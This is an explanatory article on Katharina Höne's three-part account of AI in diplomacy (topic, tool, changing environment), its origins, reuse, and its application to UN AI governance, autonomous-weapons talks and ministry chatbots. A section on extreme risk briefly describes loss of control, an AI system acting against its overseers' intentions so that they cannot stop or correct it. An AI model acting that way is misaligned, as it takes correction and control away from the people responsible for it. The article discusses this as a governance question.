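# AI as topic, tool and changing environment: Katharina Höne's three-part account of AI and diplomacy

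## Where the three-part distinction comes from and who has used it

Diplomacy is the business of representing a state abroad, negotiating with other states and reporting home. Artificial intelligence (AI) bears on that business in several ways, and people who talk about "AI and diplomacy" often have different ones in mind. In January 2019 DiploFoundation (Diplo), a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation that trains diplomats, published a report for the Finnish foreign ministry that sorts them. The report, *Mapping the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence for the conduct of diplomacy*, has Katharina Höne as its first-named author, and it distinguishes three relations between AI and diplomacy:

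- AI as a topic is AI as a matter that states discuss, negotiate or regulate together, as they did in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- AI as a tool is AI that diplomats use to do their own work, for instance a chatbot that handles consular questions.
- AI as a changing environment is AI as a cause of shifts in power, wealth and actors that alter the conditions of diplomacy, and the so-called AI arms race between the United States and China is the stock example.

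Höne gave these examples in a 2023 CEBRI-Journal interview, *I would hope that the future of digital diplomacy is less naïve*. In it, she recommended the typology as "a first orientation" for practitioners and scholars, and added that the categories are closely related in practice.

Höne came to the subject through international relations. She holds a master's degree in diplomatic studies from the University of Leicester and a doctorate in international relations theory from Aberystwyth University, according to *Katharina Höne*, a short Center for Data Innovation profile from her early years at Diplo. She was then a research associate and taught online courses on negotiation skills and education diplomacy. She later became Diplo's Director of Research, a post she held until July 2023. She also did research and training for the African Union, the European Union's diplomatic service and the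 foreign ministries of Finland, Namibia and South Africa, among others. A CEBRI-Journal interview that September introduced her as a researcher, writer and teacher on digital technology and international relations, and did not name a new employer.

### Whose idea it was

In the same interview, Höne credited the three-part distinction to Jovan Kurbalija, Diplo's founding director, who had introduced it for digital technology in general. His interest in the subject predates Diplo. In *History of Diplomacy and Technology* (Kurbalija, 2025), he recalls starting out as a diplomat in the early 1990s and writing a master's thesis in Malta on AI in diplomacy and international law. In 1996, the University of Leicester's diplomatic studies programme published his discussion paper *Information Technology and Diplomacy in a Changing Environment*.

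Kurbalija dates the three headings to that paper. In *25 years of digital (and) diplomacy*, he reread it after a quarter of a century and found its vocabulary quaint, but judged that its "tripartite conceptual framing" of environment, topics and tools still held. Under environment he put new technological elites, a changed distribution of economic and political power, and the shifting idea of sovereignty. A country that once needed representation in Detroit, the economic hub of the 1950s, now needs it in the San Francisco Bay Area. Under topics he put new subjects, such as cybersecurity and data protection, and old ones that have become digital, such as commerce, which has become e-commerce.

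This is an author's account of his own early work, and he may have made the scheme tidier in hindsight. The title of the 1996 paper does, however, put the changing environment first. Firmer evidence comes from the years just before the 2019 report, when Höne and Barbara Rosen Jacobson led a Diplo project on "data diplomacy", also for the Finnish foreign ministry. A Diplo blog post from that project, which a Serbian site reposted as BIDD's *Big data*, applies "Jovan Kurbalija's framework" to data, treating it as a tool, a topic, and a mark of the changing environment. A HuffPost article on the same research lists the same three categories and mentions AI only as one of the new tools that data gives diplomats. To reach the 2019 typology, Diplo only had to apply all three categories to AI instead of treating it just as a tool.

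*AI and the future of diplomacy* (2018), the programme for a Diplo workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, the annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, traces the three AI themes to a discussion that Diplo held in Malta in November 2017. Some seventy people attended the workshop on 13 November 2018, about ten weeks before the report came out. The organisers split them into three groups, each with its own questions. The environment group was to discuss whether a new global race was under way and how it would affect the balance of power. The topic group was to discuss whether international organisations should write rules for AI. The tool group was to discuss which diplomatic functions a machine could take over and whether anyone can program a negotiation.

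Digital Watch's *AI and the future of diplomacy* (2018) reports that Höne moderated the session and led the group on tools. Her group discussed translation, tailoring speeches to an audience and research before negotiations. But the headings were already hard to keep separate, and the group moved on to autonomous weapons, which diplomats don't use in their work.

The three headings are Kurbalija's, and Diplo's staff had applied them to AI as a group before any report existed. Höne defined each category for AI, divided the categories further, and later tried them on one branch of diplomacy, peace mediation. This order of events makes it fairly clear that "Höne's typology" is a reasonable name for the AI version but not for the original idea.

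### The 2019 report

The Finnish foreign ministry commissioned the report, and Diplo's AI Lab produced it. It was meant as an "inception study", a first survey of the subject, so readers should not expect it to test the categories against evidence. Höne summarised the report at its launch on 28 January 2019, which drew more than 150 diplomats, officials, researchers and journalists. According to Höne and Chivot's *Event Recap* (2019), the report compares national AI strategies, collects examples of AI tools that support diplomats, and looks closely at AI and human rights. The three panels that followed covered similar topics, with one on geostrategic effects, one on AI as a "cognitive tool" and one on human rights and ethics.

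Höne also told the audience that AI is an umbrella term and a moving target, and that discussions of AI in diplomacy were only about specialised AI, meaning systems built for one particular task. The point about specialised AI is now dated, as Kurbalija's 2025 book describes models that summarise complex negotiations, analyse geopolitical trends from unstructured data and help to draft diplomatic reports. The three categories still apply because they sort AI by its relation to diplomacy, regardless of how general or specialised a system is.

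The report made three recommendations to foreign ministries that wanted to take first steps:

1. Develop "input indicators" with which to measure and evaluate the ministry's work on AI. An input indicator records what an organisation puts into a task, such as money or staff time, as distinct from what comes out.
2. Train people, so that everyone in the ministry shares a general understanding of AI.
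3. Add to the existing structure a small "AI and big data unit" with the freedom to experiment with AI as a tool for diplomacy.

Philippe Lorenz, who worked on AI and foreign policy at the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, objected to the last of these on the day of the launch, arguing that one small unit for all things AI would not be enough. He said ministries would have to reorganise and find people whom the usual public-sector recruitment does not reach. Höne's version is cheap, and a ministry can start on it at once. But it assigns responsibility only for AI as a tool and doesn't specify who should negotiate about AI or follow its effects on the balance of power. Of the three measures, only training clearly serves all the categories, and none involves organising a ministry's work by the typology.

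The report contains a second typology, borrowed from science diplomacy, the study of how science and foreign policy affect each other. Scholars in that field distinguish diplomacy for science (diplomats make scientific cooperation possible), science for diplomacy (scientific cooperation improves relations between states) and science in diplomacy (scientific advice informs foreign policy). Replacing science with AI gives diplomacy for AI, AI for diplomacy and AI in diplomacy. These categories describe what people do on purpose, either for the sake of AI or with its help. The environment category mainly covers consequences that no diplomat chose, such as a shift of wealth towards the countries that build the technology, and the borrowed typology has no obvious place for them. That may be one reason why later authors adopted topic, tool and environment and mostly did not use the second typology.

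### Reuse within Diplo

Höne used the typology again in November 2019, in a DiploFoundation report on AI and peace mediation. That report applied it only to mediation, in which a third party tries to help opponents reach a settlement, whereas the earlier 2019 report had covered diplomacy in general.

The next use, in Kurbalija and Höne's *The Era of Digital Foreign Policy*, widened the subject again by replacing the report's "AI" with "digital". They define digital foreign policy as a comprehensive response to digitalisation with three parts: digital as a topic, as a tool, and as something that affects the geopolitical and economic environment. They criticise foreign ministries for having long handled these matters piecemeal, and say the typology is useful because it treats the three areas as a whole. The article, which draws on figures from October 2021, then examines the five countries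 that had published comprehensive strategies by that time: Australia, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

All the strategies, they report, touch on all three elements. The evidence for this is uneven. It consists partly of word counts, of which these are a selection, with the rate for AI worked out from their totals:

| Strategy | Total words | Data and privacy | Security | AI | AI per 1,000 words |
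|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (2021) | 23,213 | 27 | 165 | 22 | 0.9 |
| Denmark (2021) | 4,051 | 7 | 13 | 1 | 0.2 |
| France (2017) | 18,177 | 76 | 58 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Netherlands (2019) | 10,753 | 98 | 25 | 19 | 1.8 |
| Switzerland (2020) | 23,285 | 135 | 45 | 53 | 2.3 |

The counts show differences of emphasis. Australia wrote mostly about security, while the Swiss, Dutch and French strategies gave most space to data and privacy. But nearly all the terms counted, including human rights, development, health, education and the economy, are subjects that governments negotiate about. The list did not include "social media" or "chatbot", which might have picked up references to digital tools, or "competition" and "power", which might have picked up references to the changing environment. A further table of prefixes shows that Australia prefers "cyber" (425 times) and Denmark "tech" (77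 times in a short document), but this describes their vocabulary and does not help with the three-part distinction.

Kurbalija and Höne rely instead on quotation for the environment category. The Danish strategy refers to "the strategic competition between the US and China", and the Australian one places competution over technology at the centre of international politics. The tool category gets the least support, and the nearest thing to evidence for it is a passage on Australia's training of its diplomats in digital diplomacy. Kurbalija and Höne therefore show that one can read a national strategy through the three headings, but they hardly test whether the tool and environment categories identify anything that a list of topics would miss.

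Diplo has continued to use the scheme, sometimes without attaching a name to it. In a text for the 500th issue of its newsletter, Diplo addressed the debate over whether to say "digital", "cyber" or "tech" diplomacy. It advised readers to ask whether the speaker means a geopolitical landscape that AI is reshaping, digital subjects on the agenda, or the tools that diplomats use. Diplo uses the typology here to clarify terms, which is perhaps its best use.

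The fullest recent use is Kurbalija's own. *History of Diplomacy and Technology* sets out a grid of three technological revolutions (writing, electricity, and digital technology with AI) and three "dimensions" of diplomacy: the geopolitical and societal context, the agenda, and practices and tools. These dimensions match the environment, topics and tools of his earlier work. For the digital and AI revolution, Kurbalija lists the geopolitical weight of data, semiconductors, satellites and submarine cables under context, the governance of the internet and AI under agenda, and social media, video conferencing and AI tools under practice. He calls the grid a heuristic device and an initial research hypothesis, to be revisited at the end of the book. The same categories also fit the telegraph. Britain's dominance of the submarine cables belongs under context, the International Telegraph Union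 of 1865 under agenda, and ambassadors' new habit of waiting for instructions from the capital under practice. This suggests that the typology describes what any communication technology does to diplomacy and identifies nothing peculiar to AI.

### Reuse outside Diplo

Outside Diplo, many more people have cited the typology than have worked with it. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *AI's Diplomacy Disruption* (2019), a short notice written after a meeting on digital diplomacy at the Dutch embassy in Brussels, only repeats the three categories and directs readers to the report.

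Corneliu Bjola, who headed a research group on digital diplomacy at the University of Oxford, gave the typology more attention in October 2019. In *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper published by the Real Instituto Elcano, he repeats the report's complaint that discussions of AI in foreign policy lack clear terms, and offers the three categories as a remedy. He gives each category one sentence, then spends the rest of his analysis on AI as a tool in four fields: consular services, crisis management, public diplomacy and international negotiation.

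Bjola divided the "tool" category further, by the kind of decision a task requires. Consular work consists largely of "structured" decisions, which recur and follow stable procedures, so he expected AI to take hold there early. A crisis calls for "semi-structured" decisions, in which events depart from the ministry's plan and AI can help only if humans keep control. In negotiations, software can answer technical questions about existing trade agreements, but human judgement counts for more in climate talks, where the parties contest the data themselves. These distinctions give a ministry some idea of where to begin with AI. Bjola thus cites the three-part typology but argues, in effect, that its "tool" category is too coarse for practical use.

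Bjola also reports a competing way to divide the field. A 2018 study from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, co-written by Lorenz, recommended that foreign ministries set priorities by policy area: economic disruption, security and autonomous weapons, and democracy and ethics. An official responsible for a particular policy area may find this division easier to act on, but it leaves out the diplomat's own use of AI, which is a separate category in the Diplo scheme.

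Pajares Sangay (2024) organised a whole bachelor's thesis, *AI at the crossroads of diplomacy*, by the three headings, using them to sort academic articles and adding a fourth group for cross-cutting matters such as ethics and privacy. The thesis credits the classification to the Elcano Royal Institute and DiploFoundation, although Bjola had taken it from Diplo. It does not credit Kurbalija, whom Höne names as the source.

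By 2026 the vocabulary was common enough that its use is weak evidence of Höne's influence. According to Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026), a panel of German and Indian experts at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that February discussed AI as a diplomatic tool and as a subject of international relations. These match two of Höne's three headings, but Diplo itself runs Digital Watch, and the wording may be the summariser's. One of the speakers, Raphael Leuner of the German Federal Foreign Office, described data labs across the German ministries that use AI to process large volumes of documents and to support negotiations. The labs somewhat resemble the small experimental unit that Höne recommended in 2019, though nothing connects them to her report.

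No foreign ministry appears to have adopted the typology to organise its own work. The five strategies that Kurbalija and Höne studied show that governments, at least up to 2021, preferred headings that state their goals, which topic, tool and environment do not. Denmark built its strategy on responsibility, democracy and security, and Australia on values, prosperity and security. Switzerland chose digital governance, prosperity and sustainable development, cybersecurity, and digital self-determination.

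## AI as a topic that diplomats negotiate about

AI counts as a topic whether states are drafting a binding treaty on it or only exchanging speeches about it. In the 2019 report, Höne and her co-authors split this category in two. AI changes how diplomats discuss existing topics, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the seventeen goals on poverty, hunger, health and other matters that UN members set for 2030. It also brings new topics, including lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action, and the ethics and technical standards of AI.

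The development goals are now a regular part of AI diplomacy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July 2026 that AI, used well, could speed up progress on health, hunger, learning and climate (United Nations, 2026). The General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, with a mandate that includes helping AI contribute to the goals and closing digital divides between and within countries, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Delegates who specialize in hunger or schooling therefore encounter AI as part of a subject they already know, with agreed texts and established working groups.

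New topics usually lack agreed texts, but states often take them to existing forums. They discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, and they negotiated a recommendation on AI ethics at UNESCO.

### The three themes

The 2019 report also sorts AI topics by subject, into economy and business; security; and democracy, human rights and ethics. This division comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* (Scott, Heumann and Lorenz, 2018), a Stiftung Neue Verantwortung study that uses almost the same headings. Bjola presented the study's division as a competing alternative to the three-part typology, but Diplo's report places it within the typology's topic category.

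The study came out of a Berlin workshop in September 2017, held with the German foreign ministry. At that time, its authors thought, AI was "almost absent from the foreign policy agenda". They set out a problem and a programme of work for each area:

| Theme in the 2019 report | Problems in the matching area of Scott and colleagues | Work they proposed for foreign ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and business | Concentration of economic power; disruption of labour markets | Monitor AI technologies and markets; feed the data into assessments of regional instability, migration and trade; talk to like-minded states about regulation |
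| Security | Autonomous weapons; an escalating arms race; terrorists' access to AI weapons; disinformation | Update arms control; align the major powers on limits to offensive capabilities; use public diplomacy to establish moral red lines |
| Democracy, human rights and ethics | Stronger surveillance and censorship; deeper social discrimination | Pursue rights through grants, communications and multilateral policy; watch for bias in the ministry's own aid projects |

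The economic entry covers less than its title suggests. Scott and colleagues assumed that governments would promote their own AI industries, but they expected markets to move faster than policy, so they advised foreign ministries to concentrate on managing risk. They opposed a single AI office, as Lorenz did again at the 2019 launch, because economic, security and democracy desks would all need knowledge of AI. This reasoning suits existing topics particularly well because each already has a desk.

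Scott and colleagues called their three areas "an intentional prioritization" and said they were not attempting a comprehensive survey. Diplo's authors used the same areas to organise the whole topic category. This will mislead readers who assume the classification is complete, because a list of priorities can omit subjects that seem less urgent.

### Human rights as an existing topic

The 2019 report examines human rights more closely than any other existing topic, in a chapter by Lee Hibbard and Marília Maciel that considers how AI affects privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. States had obligations on all three long before AI reached the agenda, notably under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. AI changes how a government or company can breach them, and how hard a breach is to notice.

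The covenant prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Facial recognition makes such interference easier, because a camera can now identify people whom nobody had singled out. Scott and colleagues give the example of Chinese police who displayed the names of jaywalkers on roadside billboards. Privacy also has an economic side. Höne and Chivot write that, at the report's launch, the security researcher Maaike Verbruggen warned that some countries might use data privacy as an excuse to keep data to themselves and gain a competitive advantage. A negotiator may therefore have to judge whether a privacy objection is sincere.

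AI can lead to discrimination that no one intends. A system that learns from past decisions about loans, jobs or policing can reproduce the bias in those decisions, and the people it disadvantages may never find out why. On freedom of expression, Scott and colleagues expected AI to open new opportunities for speech and civic activity but also to greatly strengthen censorship. A government can censor speakers using the same content-sorting techniques that help readers find them.

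Treating these issues as human rights questions, rather than as a new subject called AI ethics, has a practical advantage. Brian Parai of Global Affairs Canada argued at the launch that states have already defined and agreed on human rights and can measure them, whereas debates on ethics have no such common basis. He concluded that the existing framework could accommodate AI. His argument is stronger on which values apply than on what a ministry has to do when it buys a system whose workings it can't inspect, since the 1966 covenant offers no procedure for that.

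The UN's human rights office has since worked on this procedural gap. Its June 2026 report makes due diligence the central duty, meaning that states should look for possible harm systematically, prevent it where they can and provide a remedy where they can't. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the duty covers the design, development, purchase, sale, deployment and operation of AI, with particular attention to high-risk public and military uses. In July, Peggy Hicks of the same office chaired a thematic session devoted to human rights at the Global Dialogue, according to an automatic UN transcript. The rights themselves haven't changed, which supports the 2019 report's decision to treat human rights as an existing topic.

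### Höne on consensus and an AI agency

In her 2023 CEBRI-Journal interview, Höne was asked whether states could overcome their differences on AI. She began by distinguishing unanimity from consensus, as she had learned to do from Geoff Berridge, her former professor of diplomacy. Unanimity requires everyone to agree explicitly, while consensus requires only that nobody object within a given time. On that definition, she thought a global consensus on general principles was "very much possible". UNESCO's 2021 recommendation was one example, and she expected another from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members were to agree on in September 2024.

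Höne acknowledged that consensus favours the lowest common denominator, especially among almost 200 states and many other participants, so she regarded such agreements as only a starting point. She thought a global forum open to all was needed next, because groups of states were drifting apart and regulating AI in different ways. She cited their varied reactions to the release of ChatGPT as an example.

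Guterres and others had suggested going further and creating an international agency for AI. Höne had three questions about it:

1. Would it duplicate the work of existing bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies?
2. Should it deal with AI in general, or with something narrower, such as the effect of AI on peace and security?
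3. Would binding international law stand behind it? Without that, she said, an agency would "remain toothless".

She wanted an agency to act as the secretariat of a legally binding International AI Convention, and did not think another advisory body would be enough.

Höne's argument leaves unclear how nearly 200 states would agree on a binding convention if consensus among them yields only general principles. She did not say whether she would accept a treaty among fewer states or one adopted by majority vote. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, had been more pessimistic at the 2019 launch. He thought multilateral cooperation was already failing and wanted companies, civil society and academia to share the work with governments.

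### What states have agreed since 2023

The Compact came about as Höne expected. States adopted it in September 2024 and committed in it to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly settled the terms for the Dialogue and for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The panel has 40 members from all UN regions, who serve in a personal capacity. CADE (2026) reports that the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It presented its findings to governments at the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

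This is roughly the open forum that Höne had asked for, and all 193 UN members had a place in it. The panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue provides for discussion, but neither can bind a state, which is the weakness she predicted. Outside the UN, the Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. It is the kind of treaty she wanted, though it began as a regional project and has no worldwide agency.

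Her worry about duplication has come true even without an agency. IISD reports that the Dialogue took place in Geneva in the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit and the forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, another UN process on digital policy. Weeks earlier, AI executives had joined the G7 leaders' summit at Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A small foreign ministry would have struggled to send someone who knew the subject to each of these meetings.

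#### The talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are a harder test of Höne's argument because the subject is specific and many states want binding rules. They also belong in the environment category because they alter the military balance. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm and decides by consensus. Its members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Travers (2026) explained beforehand, in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, that they would consider what could form the basis of a future instrument. Midway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

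The meeting nevertheless ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. Russia had blocked the agenda on the opening day, and at the end it refused the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its content and legal force open. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, lists the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of a binding treaty, and notes that the talks missed a deadline set by Guterres. An expert group will continue drafting until 2028, and its recommendation is meant to address whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

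Höne's definition of consensus explains both this outcome and the Compact. Silence counts as agreement under that definition, so a single objection is enough to prevent consensus. States rarely object to general principles that don't constrain them, but a state that is developing autonomous weapons has a strong reason to object to a ban. The case is also relevant to her question about scope. The narrower subject made the talks more concrete, but it did not make agreement easier, because military powers had a direct stake in it.

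Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, blamed the consensus principle itself and called the result "an empty agreement". Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the convention, as a group of states did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines after talks within the convention had produced only partial restrictions. A LAWS treaty made this way could be strict, but it would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless they chose to join.

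#### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

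US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The commitment largely overlaps with the subject of the LAWS negotiations, where the United States opposed binding rules in the same month. An oral understanding lets both governments decide later what "involved" means, which may be why it was easier to reach.

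Bilateral talks do not need a text that nearly 200 states will tolerate, but they exclude every other country, including those Höne feared would fall behind. So far they have produced an incident channel and some parallel statements, which is less than the UN has put in writing. However, the channel could be useful in an emergency in a way that an annual conference could not.

### Extreme risk and loss of control

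Diplo was familiar with the idea that AI might endanger humanity when it prepared the 2019 report. The description of its 2018 workshop, published by the IGF (2018), quotes the entrepreneur Elon Musk on AI as "a fundamental risk" to civilisation. Höne and her co-authors wrote that claims of existential risk must be "carefully examined and challenged". Their scepticism fitted Höne's view at the time that AI in diplomacy meant only specialised systems. It also fitted the source of the three themes, in which Scott and colleagues mention the Singularity (the idea that machine intelligence will surpass human ability and transform civilisation) but turn at once to nearer concerns.

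By 2023 Höne's tone had changed. She spoke of the "potentially devastating and far-reaching consequences" of some AI applications, and said she wanted binding law because the situation was serious. That year she also joined a consultation on AI governance held by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, as part of a group the Future of Life Institute had assembled.

Höne had come to take severe harm more seriously, but there is no sign that she had adopted the view the 2019 report was meant to challenge. She mentioned the consultation to illustrate how hard consensus is, and taking part in a group does not commit anyone to the convener's opinions. Her word "devastating" is weaker than "existential", and she applied it to some applications of AI, not to AI becoming uncontrollable. Elsewhere in the interview she compared AI tools to a hammer, which people can use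 to build or destroy, and said that responsibility lies in the decisions of the people who make and deploy them.

Loss of control, unlike misuse, means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Governments now discuss closely related issues. The UN panel has warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and China's phrase about human control, though vague, is broad enough to cover more than weapons.

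Of the three themes, security is the closest fit for loss of control, and a ministry could reasonably file it there. But the security problems that Scott and colleagues describe involve a hostile state or a terrorist group with AI weapons, and their remedies are arms control and non-proliferation. With loss of control, the danger may come from a company's own system, with no enemy involved, and rival governments may share an interest in preventing it. Diplomats would then need to discuss how developers test and contain their models, which doesn't fit well under any of the three headings. The UN panel's preliminary report has seven domains, and in the list published by UN News (2026), "management, governance and reliability" is a separate domain from security and from human rights.

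The broader category of AI as a topic includes anything about AI that states negotiate, so loss of control belongs there as a new topic. The three themes came from a 2018 list of priorities and would need a fourth heading, the safety of AI systems themselves, to cover it.

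## AI as a tool that diplomats use

The 2019 report's analysis of where diplomats could use AI as a tool begins with the functions of diplomacy in the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty on embassies and their staff. Höne and her co-authors add consular services, such as help for citizens in trouble abroad. They then break each function into tasks and ask which of these AI can assist, augment or automate.

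The convention lists five functions. With consular services they make six, and one task from each shows how the method works:

| Function | A task within it | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the state | Delivering a routine statement | Present it through a synthetic spokesperson |
| Protecting the state's interests and citizens | Following new laws in the host country | Flag bills that would hurt exporters |
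| Negotiating | Checking how earlier agreements worded a clause | Find and compare the passages |
| Learning about local conditions and reporting home | Reading the local press | Translate and summarise it |
| Promoting friendly relations | Judging how the public received a campaign | Sort the reactions by tone |
| Consular services | Answering a traveller who has lost a passport | Draft the reply |

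Diplomatic functions such as negotiation are too broad for a single judgment about how much AI can help. Negotiating includes looking up precedents, guessing how far the other side will go and attending long dinners, and software helps with these to very different degrees.

### Assisted, augmented and automated intelligence

With assisted intelligence, software speeds up a task that a person was going to do anyway. An official who needs to know the textile provisions in a dozen trade agreements can use a program to find the passages before reading them.

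Augmented intelligence gives people something they could hardly produce alone, such as a forecast from thousands of past votes. In a 2022 study with the German foreign ministry, the Berlin think tank SWP examined whether AI could predict how states behave in the UN General Assembly. Sevin and Eken (2024) describe one of the study's examples in *Yet another turn*. It combines voting records with data on each state's economy, type of government, diplomatic capabilities and membership of other organisations. A diplomat with such a forecast still has to decide whom to lobby. SWP considered the systems too prone to error to replace an experienced diplomat's judgement.

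Automated intelligence performs the whole task, as when a ministry reads foreign newspapers through translation software without involving a translator. Slunkin (2025), a former diplomat, suggests in the Harvard paper *AI-Powered Diplomacy* that AI could replace translators and simultaneous interpreters within a few years. AI still needs closer supervision with rarer languages, and interpreting devices need safeguards against leaks.

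The level depends on both the software and how a ministry organises the work. Slunkin reports that at the British Foreign Office a language model drafts answers to routine consular emails about lost passports or marriage documents, and officers approve or edit them. This is assistance if an officer rewrites half the drafts, but it becomes automation if the officer approves them all unread, even though a human is formally in charge.

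The same problem arises with StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job panels* (2025) describes a plan to use it to pick the officers who sit on the department's promotion panels. If officials simply accept the names, the chatbot has done the whole task. The 2019 method misses this case because it starts from the Vienna Convention's list of diplomatic functions, which does not include choosing panel members. A ministry that follows the method will overlook its own administration, where a good deal of the current use of AI takes place.

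### The Cognitive Trade Advisor

The 2019 report's main example is the Cognitive Trade Advisor, a prototype that the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, developed with IBM. It dealt with rules of origin, the criteria for deciding which country a product comes from. Negotiators need these rules because a tariff cut in a trade agreement normally covers only goods from the partner country. If Canada lowers its duty on Brazilian bicycles, the two countries must decide whether a bicycle with a Chinese frame and Japanese gears is Brazilian. They might require a minimum share of local value or a particular manufacturing step, and the rule can differ by product.

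Small delegations were struggling with the volume of text. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, compares the 1985 US–Israel agreement, which has 22 articles and fewer than 8,000 words, to the US–Singapore agreement of about two decades later, which has 20 chapters and some 70,000 words. At the launch, UNCTAD's Bonapas Onguglo pointed out that negotiators also change posts and take their knowledge with them, according to Digital Watch's *Shaping an intelligent tech and trade initiative* (2018).

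The developers started from an ongoing negotiation between Canada and the South American bloc Mercosur, and collected the agreements that each side had signed with other partners. Two diplomats labelled passages in these texts by hand so that IBM's Watson system could learn to recognise similar ones. Negotiators could then ask an assistant named Adam questions. The International Chamber of Commerce's *ICC launches Artificial Intelligence tool for Trade Negotiations* (2018) gives the example of asking which rule of origin applies to a particular product. Users could also look up the standard that an agreement set for a whole industry, or analyse a country's past agreements to work out its strategy.

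Daniel Feffer, who founded the project, called this augmented intelligence. The label suits the analysis of a country's strategy, which would take a small team weeks, but looking up the rule for one product is closer to assistance.

The advisor's training covered only rules of origin, so it could not have answered a question about patents or fishing subsidies. Gabriel Petrus of the chamber's Brazilian branch said there were plans to extend it to other areas of trade. Each new area would have needed its own texts and annotators.

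There is little evidence that the tool worked well. The chamber promised shorter preparation and better use of delegates' time, but its announcement contains no measurements. UNCTAD relied on a comparison from commercial law, in which 20 lawyers and an AI system looked for risks in five non-disclosure agreements. The lawyers averaged 85% accuracy and took 92 minutes, while the system reached 94% in 26 seconds. But non-disclosure agreements are short and much alike, and lawyers broadly agree on what makes a clause risky. Whether a rule of origin is good depends on which industries a government wants to protect, so reading old agreements quickly solves only the first part of the problem.

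The German and British foreign ministries were also exploring systems for crisis early warning, which had similar limits. The software searches records of past conflicts, news reports and economic data for signs of coming violence, and analysts then decide whether a warning is justified. A system built for this purpose could not have helped with a trade agreement.

### The end of the specialised-AI premise

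Höne and her co-authors assumed that all AI was like this and that every new task required a newly trained system. That was a fair description in 2019, and it remained true of some impressive systems for several years. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI that played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. According to IP Quarterly, Cicero scored more than double the average of its human competitors, and only one of 82 players said they suspected it was not human. Yet Cicero could negotiate only within that game, where the map, the rules and the goal never change.

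A single general-purpose language model can summarise a speech, translate it, compare it with last year's and draft a reply, without being retrained for each task. An article in the Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, finds that the gains come from tools the State Department already has, such as Google's Gemini, and not from custom systems with "seven-figure price tags". A licence for the office software that includes Gemini costs $36 a month at list price, while an overseas position costs more than $350 an hour, so saving a few minutes each month would cover the licence.

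Diplomats have therefore found uses for AI that no central unit planned. In The Foreign Service Journal's examples, instructors turn procedural manuals into material that new officers can chat with and ask questions. A communications team uses language models to come up with campaigns, makes the images with AI and tracks the public's reaction with media analysis software. Under the 2019 premise, each use would have been a separate project with its own budget.

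In 2019, breaking diplomacy into tasks helped a ministry decide which system to build. Now that an official can try AI on a task in minutes, the breakdown is mainly useful for deciding what staff may do with AI and how carefully someone must check the result.

Specialised knowledge is still important, even if specialised systems are less so. A general model has no record of what a country's delegation said in a closed meeting unless someone supplies one. Slunkin therefore wants the State Department to develop models for negotiation, starting with declassified archives and completed talks, and to involve people who have taken part in real negotiations. Language is another weak point. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* reports that a speaker at a session on MOVE 37, a project to develop AI tools for negotiators, cited cases in which models working in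 a single language had misrepresented negotiators' views.

### What foreign ministries use now

The most detailed figures come from the US State Department, which introduced its chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026) reports that by June 2026 StateChat had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98% of American diplomatic posts. The department has a workforce of 80,000, so roughly three-quarters of its staff have used the chatbot.

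The department had an obvious need for help with text. Its staff produced an average of 6,300 cables (formal reports between posts and headquarters) every day in 2023. The US government's Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) paid $18.2 million to introduce generative AI, and TMF's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* lists the returns:

- Users save two hours a week on average.
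- The most common uses together save 20,000 hours a week.
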